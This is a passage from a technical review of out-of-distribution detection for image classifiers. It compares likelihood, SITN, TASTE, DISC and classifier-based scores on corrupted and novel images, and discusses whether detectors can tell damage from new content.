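$$\frac{v_k\,\sigma_t^2}{v_k + \sigma_t^2},$$

is the same for every image. Any response to corruption would have to come from structure that a Gaussian model leaves out.

### Testing the latent code

Bomatter and colleagues propose Signal in the Noise (SITN), a method that tests the code z a flow assigns to an image instead of using the image's likelihood. If the flow is good and the image comes from the training distribution, the 3,072 values in z should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. SITN compares the distribution of the values with the standard normal using the Anderson–Darling statistic. A second statistic, the standard deviation of the values' power spectrum divided by its mean, detects correlations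 between the values and is about 1 when they are independent. SITN ranks each statistic among those of clean validation images and keeps the more extreme rank.

If the flow only rescaled every pattern to variance 1, and there were equally many coarse, middle and fine patterns, noise would raise the variance of the code to 1.37 and the spectral ratio to 1.10. Blur would lower the variance to 0.42 and raise the ratio to 1.74. Contrast loss would lower the variance to 0.25 but leave the ratio at 1, because halving every value does not change the shape of the spectrum. All three corruptions should then be easy to detect from the variance alone.

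The measured AUROCs, in percent and with the severities pooled, are less tidy.

| Corruption | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Gaussian blur | 20 | 68 | 82 | 75 |
| Motion blur | 26 | 53 | 65 | 90 |
| Contrast loss | 19 | 69 | 70 | 60 |
| Fog | 33 | 48 | 49 | 64 |
| JPEG compression | 45 | 44 | 65 | 97 |
| Pixelation | 61 | 57 | 59 | 95 |
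| Brightness | 68 | 62 | 77 | 82 |
| Average, all 19 | 59 | 69 | 78 | 85 |

SITN has the best average and never falls below 60%. It stands out on JPEG compression and pixelation because the other scores detect both poorly. The spectral ratio accounts for most of the detection of motion blur and pixelation, while the Anderson–Darling statistic is better on brightness. SITN is worse than the plain likelihood on Gaussian noise.

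The score detects contrast loss least well, although contrast loss should be easy to detect under the rescaling model. That model treats the flow as a fixed rescaling, but a trained flow's training data included hazy photographs, so it may give a washed-out picture much the same kind of code as a sharp one. Including mild severities also lowers the pooled figure.

The flow also handles large areas of constant colour poorly, leaving visible patches in the code. SITN therefore wrongly flags some ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, as typicality does. Across the CIFAR-10 test set, though, Bomatter and colleagues found no strong relation between SITN's score and image complexity, whereas they did find one for the likelihood, typicality and DoSE.

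Users can set SITN's false alarm rate using only clean images, and Bomatter and colleagues prove a bound on how far the actual rate can differ from the nominal one. The bound is loose for calibration sets of ordinary size. With 5,000 images and a nominal rate of 5%, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the actual rate is at most about 20%. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the actual rate stayed close to the nominal one.

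### Adding the classifier

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, combine a diffusion model with the deployed classifier, so that the detector responds mainly to changes that affect the classifier's answer. Their score is

$$\mathcal{L}_p f(x) = \Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x) \cdot \nabla f(x),$$

where f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives its chosen class and Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f. The diffusion model supplies ∇ log p(x). Under suitable conditions the score averages zero over the training distribution. Over another distribution q, its average is

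$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right],$$

so a shift counts only to the extent that it lies in directions to which the classifier is sensitive. On handwritten digits this worked as intended. Moving a digit around the frame changed neither the classifier's accuracy nor the average score, while rotating it lowered the accuracy and raised the score.

On CIFAR-10-C, TASTE responds to noise and blur about equally, but weakly. Its AUROC was 63.3% on Gaussian noise, 62.1% on Gaussian blur and 68.5% on contrast loss, and averaged 61.9% over all corruptions. The classifier's plain softmax confidence did almost the same (63.4%, 61.7% and 69.5%, with an average of 61.2% over all corruptions), so the diffusion model adds very little here.

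One possible reason is that Kozyra and Reinert rank CIFAR-10 images by the signed score. If f were linear, noise and blur in the three-pattern model would change the spread of the score but leave it symmetric around zero, so ranking by the signed score would give an AUROC of exactly 50%. Softmax probabilities are not linear, so the real score can have an AUROC above 50%, but it may still lose information that its absolute value would keep.

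A low AUROC doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw in TASTE, because the test counts every corrupted photograph as an outlier, including those that the classifier still labels correctly. By design, TASTE should not flag many of these.

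## Whether a detector can tell corruption from new content

All four views would be easier to apply if a detector could identify the kind of shift in an input. If it reported familiar content with heavy grain, a maintenance engineer could check the camera, while someone looking only for new classes could pass the photograph to the classifier. Much of the evidence on whether this is possible comes from detectors that use a classifier's outputs or features, rather than detectors based on generative models. The two kinds can respond to the same corruption in opposite ways.

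### Different causes, same score

In the three-pattern model, noise raises the average negative log-likelihood of photographs from 1.5 to 2.055 nats. Unfamiliar images would produce the same increase if they matched the training photographs except that their coarse pattern had a variance of 2.11 instead of 1. The table gives average negative log-likelihoods in nats.

| Images | Coarse pattern | Middle pattern | Fine pattern | Total |
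|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Noisy, familiar | 0.505 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 2.055 |
| Clean, unfamiliar | 1.055 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.055 |
| Blurred, unfamiliar | 1.055 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 1.185 |

The likelihood depends only on the sum of the three terms, which is the same for the noisy photographs and the clean unfamiliar images. A detector that scored the terms separately would find most of the noise in the fine pattern and all of the new content in the coarse one. Viviers and colleagues' definition of covariate shift suggests a similar split, into the likelihood of the coarse picture and the likelihood of the fine detail given that picture.

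Real outliers are harder to distinguish from corrupted inputs. Images of house numbers have less fine detail than CIFAR-10 photographs, and so do blurred photographs of cats. Contrast loss could also be mistaken for new content, as it could under that definition.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Jaziri and colleagues, proves that any single score has this weakness for some pair of shifts, unless the score fully determines the input. The proof extends a theorem of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, who split the inputs that share a score into two groups, A and B, and build a new distribution, Q₁, by making A rarer by a factor λ. Jaziri and colleagues build a second distribution, Q₂, by making B rarer instead. If A and B are equally common in the training distribution and λ is one half, A makes up a third of the inputs with that score under Q₁ and two thirds under Q₂. Q₁ and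 Q₂ differ from each other and from the training distribution, but the scores have the same distribution under all three.

Jaziri and colleagues use this result to argue for replacing the single score with a list of scores. But the proof also holds for a list, even one of a hundred scores, as long as different images can share the same list. Whether a list helps therefore depends on which shifts occur in practice.

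### New objects in a familiar style

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built a test set, ImageNet-OOD, to separate content from style. It shows new objects in the usual kind of photograph. Its 31,807 photographs cover 637 classes outside the standard 1,000, and all come from the larger ImageNet collection that also supplied the standard classes. The researchers spent 20 hours choosing the classes by hand and dropped any that people could easily confuse with a standard one, such as the viola, which looks almost the same as a violin.

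They then sorted these photographs into 100 groups by distance from the nearest training image, and did the same with the ImageNet-R renditions of known classes. A separate network, trained on other photographs without labels, supplied the distances. At similar distances, three newer scores detected the renditions better than the new classes: ViM; ReAct, which caps unusually strong activations inside the classifier; and energy, which combines the classifier's raw outputs for all classes into one number. The gap was statistically significant for all three scores, but the comparison depends on how well the separate network measures visual distance.

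A single photograph of an ostrich shows the same effect. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on it, the classifier still recognized the ostrich, and the classifier's confidence fell only from about 100% to 98%. Before the zoom, every score ranked the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class photographs. Afterwards, softmax still ranked it as more familiar than 95.3% of them, but for ViM and ReAct the figure fell to just over 61%.

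The next table shows how well several scores detect new classes when the familiar images are clean, corrupted or restyled. The figures are AUROCs in percent, averaged over 13 networks.

| Score | Clean | Corrupted | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
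| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

None of the nine scores in the study exceeds 56% when the familiar images are corrupted. Most of these detectors rate corrupted photographs of known objects about as unfamiliar as clean photographs of new objects, or more so.

ViM's good results on earlier tests may be partly due to this sensitivity. ViM beat softmax by 4.3 percentage points on OpenImage-O, whose outliers come from a different photo collection, but the lead disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. ViM was probably detecting the change of collection as well as the new objects on OpenImage-O.

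If we define outliers as inputs the classifier gets wrong, high scores for renditions may be reasonable, since ResNet-50 misclassifies most of them. The ostrich's high score is harder to justify by that definition, because the classifier labeled it correctly.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also ran seven detectors on ResNet-50 networks with random parameters. Because these networks have learned nothing, no image should look more familiar than any other, and every AUROC should be about 50%. New classes scored about that, but heavily blurred photographs looked like outliers, and very noisy ones looked more familiar than clean ones. A plausible reason is that noise produces strong activations in random filters and blur produces weak ones, while many detectors treat strong outputs as a sign of familiarity. Likelihood usually has the opposite bias, making blurred images look familiar and noisy ones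 look like outliers. A detector can therefore react strongly to corruption without having learned anything about the training images.

### Scores before and after adding shifted images

The full-spectrum benchmarks count shifted images of known classes as in-distribution. Yang, Zhou and Liu report results both with and without the shifted images only for the digits benchmark, where most of the shifted images are house numbers. The detectors again rely on a classifier. SEM, the researchers' own score, corrects for image style. The table shows AUROCs in percent, first without the shifted digits and then with them.

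| Score | Letters | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.8 → 32.5 | 99.4 → 39.7 | 98.7 → 52.2 |
| Energy | 99.7 → 25.5 | 99.9 → 37.6 | 99.9 → 51.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.4 → 79.1 | 99.7 → 60.4 | 99.3 → 68.0 |
| SEM | 99.5 → 96.7 | 95.0 → 80.2 | 94.2 → 69.3 |

The pooled figures understate the problem. The AUROC is an average over all 45,330 in-distribution images, and only 10,000 of those are ordinary MNIST digits. If the energy score still has an AUROC of 99.7% for letters against those 10,000, its AUROC for letters against the shifted digits must be about 4.5%, which means it almost always ranks a house number as more out-of-distribution than a letter.

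A score can also do very well on the ordinary test without using any information about content. SEM's density for image style, used alone, had an AUROC of at least 99.8% on all three outlier sets in the table when the test included no shifted digits.

SEM holds up best, though the correction for style may not be the main reason. Without the correction, the density of the classifier's final features averaged 87.3% on near outliers (letters and clothing) in the full-spectrum test, and dividing by the style density raised this to only 88.5%. The correction helped more on far outliers, such as CIFAR-10 photographs and textures, where it raised the average from 60.8% to 69.7%.

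House numbers are a drastic change of setting, so we can learn little about grain or blur from the digits benchmark. The objects benchmark is closer to the grainy cat because its in-distribution set includes corrupted CIFAR-10 images. With CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution set, softmax reached 70.2%, energy 63.9%, Mahalanobis 72.1% and SEM 74.7%. For a rough comparison without shifted images, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) measured 88.9% for softmax and 88.8% for energy on the same two datasets in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*. They used a larger network, so the shifted images may not account for the whole difference.

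### Splitting a classifier's score in two

Tian and colleagues tried to give each kind of shift its own score. A classifier turns an image into a feature vector **f** and computes a raw output for each class i from its angle φᵢ to a weight vector **w**ᵢ:

$$l_i = \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{w}_i \rVert \cos\varphi_i.$$

To measure confidence, they take the largest output minus the average output. With M classes, this difference lies within ln M of the divergence between the classifier's prediction and an even spread over all classes. It also splits into two factors:

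$$\max_j l_j - \frac1M\sum_i l_i = \underbrace{\lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert}_{\text{length}} \times \underbrace{\Big(\max_j \lVert \mathbf{w}_j \rVert\cos\varphi_j - \frac1M\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{w}_i \rVert\cos\varphi_i\Big)}_{\text{direction}}.$$

They expect corruption to weaken the activations and so shorten the vector, and new content to make the vector point less clearly towards any one class. They also changed the network's training to make both factors more sensitive. The AUROCs for a network trained on CIFAR-10, in percent, show how well the split worked.

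| Outliers | Length | Direction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (new classes) | 89.1 | 91.3 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C (corruption) | 76.8 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| House numbers (both) | 99.4 | 98.4 | 99.5 |

Each factor responds to both shifts and is only two or three percentage points better at detecting the one it was meant for, which is far from enough to identify the shift in a single image. In a network with ordinary training, direction was more sensitive than length even to motion blur. The gap between the two was wider when the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and the new classes came from CIFAR-10, with 79.7% for direction and 60.7% for length.

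Tian and colleagues count the house numbers in the last row as a change of both style and content, so a detector that had to choose one label for them would be wrong either way. A grainy photograph of a fox would pose the same problem for a system trained only on cats and dogs. For such images, it would be better for a detector to report damage and new content separately.

### Blurred images as negative examples

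Choi and Chung (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Blurring*, directly addressed the bias towards blurred images with a detector that needs no labels. One network, f, learns to reproduce the output of another network, g, on the training images. The parameters of g are random and fixed. The match should be worse on unfamiliar images, so the detector uses the squared difference between the two outputs as its outlier score.

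On CIFAR-10, this detector had the same bias as likelihood. Blur lowered the average score by about 8%, while noise a fifth as strong as the image raised it by about 14%. Blurred photographs also had a lower loss than the originals under a VQ-VAE, a kind of variational autoencoder.

Choi and Chung therefore made blurred copies of the training images and gave f a different random target for them:

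$$\min_f \sum_{x \in \text{clean}} \lVert f(x) - g_0(x) \rVert^2 + \sum_{x \in \text{blurred}} \lVert f(x) - g_1(x) \rVert^2.$$

The score for a new image is still its distance from the clean target g₀. Images were blurred by splitting each colour channel into simple patterns and deleting the weakest, in some cases 28 out of 32.

The AUROC for house numbers rose from 21.1% to 98.1%. Part of this improvement depended on tuning, because Choi and Chung chose the amount of blur using 1,000 images from the outlier set. When they instead used three evenly spaced levels of blur, without looking at outliers, the AUROC was still 96.7%. The type of blur mattered more, since the AUROC reached only 62.4% with Gaussian blur.

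This is a good fix for the house-number result, but it does not help tell corruption from new content. Because the detector learned to reject blur, it also rejected house numbers, and it gives both a high score.

The second target could in principle supply the missing information. An image close to g₀ would count as clean, one close to g₁ as blurred, and one far from both as something else. Choi and Chung do not use g₁ this way. Smooth images of house numbers might also be close to g₁, in which case the detector would classify them as blurred photographs.

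### DISC and the denoising path

DISC, the method that Jaziri and colleagues propose, uses a diffusion model to identify the type of shift. They train the model on in-distribution images without labels. To examine an image x, they add noise of strength σ to get x_σ, and the model restores it to D_σ(x_σ). They then compare the images before and after restoration in several ways:

- Squared error measures changes in individual pixel values.
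- LPIPS measures differences in the features of a pretrained network.
- SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and texture.
- Local complexity measures how stable the model's internal representation is when the input changes slightly.
- Histograms of texture and of wavelets, which record detail at different scales, show whether restoration has changed the fine structure.

Repeating the M comparisons at N noise levels gives a vector of M × N numbers,

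$$s(x) = \big[\,d^{(m)}\big(x_{\sigma_i},\, D_{\sigma_i}(x_{\sigma_i})\big)\,\big]_{m=1,\dots,M;\; i=1,\dots,N},$$

where each d is one of the measures. Jaziri and colleagues used 20 noise levels for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. (Their implementation notes compare the restored image with the original x for some measures, not with x_σ.) Different shifts should leave different traces along this path, since the model fills in fine detail at low noise levels and has to guess the overall structure at high ones.

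For ordinary detection, an algorithm called an isolation forest learns what the vectors of in-distribution images look like and flags unusual ones. Jaziri and colleagues identified the type of shift either by grouping the outliers with K-means, which needs no labels, or by training a small neural network on labelled examples of each type. They compared DISC with individual classifier scores and with a vector combining those scores. All figures are percentages.

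| Training set and method | Detection AUROC | Type accuracy, K-means | Type accuracy, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 49.4 | 49.6 |
| CIFAR-10, pooled scores | – | 49.1 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10, DISC | 82.6 | 51.2 | 71.3 |
| ImageNet, Mahalanobis | 64.0 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| ImageNet, pooled scores | – | 23.4 | 33.7 |
| ImageNet, DISC | 74.0 | 47.8 | 62.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the pooled classifier scores identify types about as well as DISC, so the gain over a single score comes from having several numbers and does not require a diffusion model. On ImageNet, DISC identifies types much better than the pooled scores do.

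However, the "types" in these tests are individual datasets or alterations, not the two broad categories of corruption and new content. The CIFAR-10 types are adversarial attacks, mirror images, photographs with a black patch, butterflies and handwritten digits, and none of them is noise, blur or contrast loss. The ImageNet types are photographs chosen to fool classifiers, a set of new objects, corrupted photographs, CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

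Some of these are very easy to recognize. Suppose the five ImageNet types are equally common, and a classifier always recognizes the handwritten digits and the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures but guesses among the other three. Its accuracy would be

$$\tfrac25 + \tfrac35 \cdot \tfrac13 = 60\%,$$

almost as high as DISC's 62.0%. DISC may do better than this on the hard types and worse on the easy ones, but the overall accuracy cannot settle it. (Another table in the paper gives 72.1% for DISC with a trained network, without explaining the difference.) A table of which types the network confuses with which would be much more useful here than another average.

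DISC also barely detects ordinary corruption. Its AUROC is 55.7% for corrupted ImageNet photographs, 65.8% for the new objects and 98.9% for handwritten digits. LPIPS alone does better on the corrupted photographs, at 60.6%. A system that has to flag an image before naming its type would miss most of the corrupted photographs unless it also rejected many clean ones.

Using several measures improves accuracy more than using many noise levels. With a trained network on ImageNet, squared error alone identified 39.1% of types and SSIM alone 50.3%, compared with 62.0% for all the measures together. In another comparison, which kept all the measures, the best single noise level gave 56.8% and the whole path of noise levels gave 60.6%. Since each noise level needs extra runs of a large model, a designer might accept the lower accuracy of a single level.

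The trained network also needs labelled examples of every type, and K-means needs the number of types specified in advance. Neither can identify a fault that nobody anticipated. The network would assign it to the known type it most resembled.

### Density and classifier scores on text

For text, some evidence suggests that generative models and classifiers could complement each other as detectors. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), Arora, Huang and He distinguish semantic shift from background shift, a change in style or subject that leaves the task the same. For example, restaurant reviews would be a background shift for a system trained to judge opinions in film reviews. Across 14 pairs of English datasets, detectors based on a language model's likelihood caught background shift better, while those based on a classifier's confidence caught semantic shift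 better.

If images behaved the same way, a low likelihood with a confident classifier would suggest familiar content in an unfamiliar form. Blur and contrast loss would break this rule, since they usually raise an image's likelihood. A change of subject also differs from damage such as typing errors, so the result does not show that the same division would work for corrupted text.

### Corrupted images of new content

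Corruption can also affect images that a detector should flag even without it. In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) tested whether corruption makes such images easier to detect by applying 22 corruptions to outliers for CIFAR-10 classifiers. They set each detector to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and counted how many outliers it missed.

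The effect of corruption depended on its type and on the images. Without corruption, the Mahalanobis detector missed 7.3% of the ImageNet photographs and 10.8% of those from VOC12, another photo collection. Blurring and geometric changes increased these rates about fivefold, but slightly reduced misses on handwritten digits and on a set of internet photographs. Noise tended to make outliers easier to detect.

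The three-pattern model shows how blur could hide new content from a likelihood threshold. The unfamiliar images in the first table score 2.055 nats when clean, compared with 1.5 for familiar photographs. Blurring lowers their score to 1.185, which makes them appear more familiar than the familiar photographs. Their coarse pattern still scores twice the normal amount, so a detector that scores each pattern separately could flag them.

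Corruption also had mixed effects in Yang, Zhou and Liu's objects benchmark. Replacing clean CIFAR-100 images with corrupted ones raised the AUROC of softmax from 70.2% to 74.1% and that of energy from 63.9% to 68.4%, but lowered that of Mahalanobis from 72.1% to 68.1%.

Ordinary blur can therefore be enough to get an image past a detector, though deliberate attacks are far more effective. When Song and colleagues altered each pixel value in ImageNet photographs by at most eight brightness levels, the Mahalanobis detector missed 88.7% of the altered photographs. Training the classifier to resist such attacks cut the miss rate to 47.9%, but the detector then missed 46.0% of the unaltered photographs, up from 7.3%.
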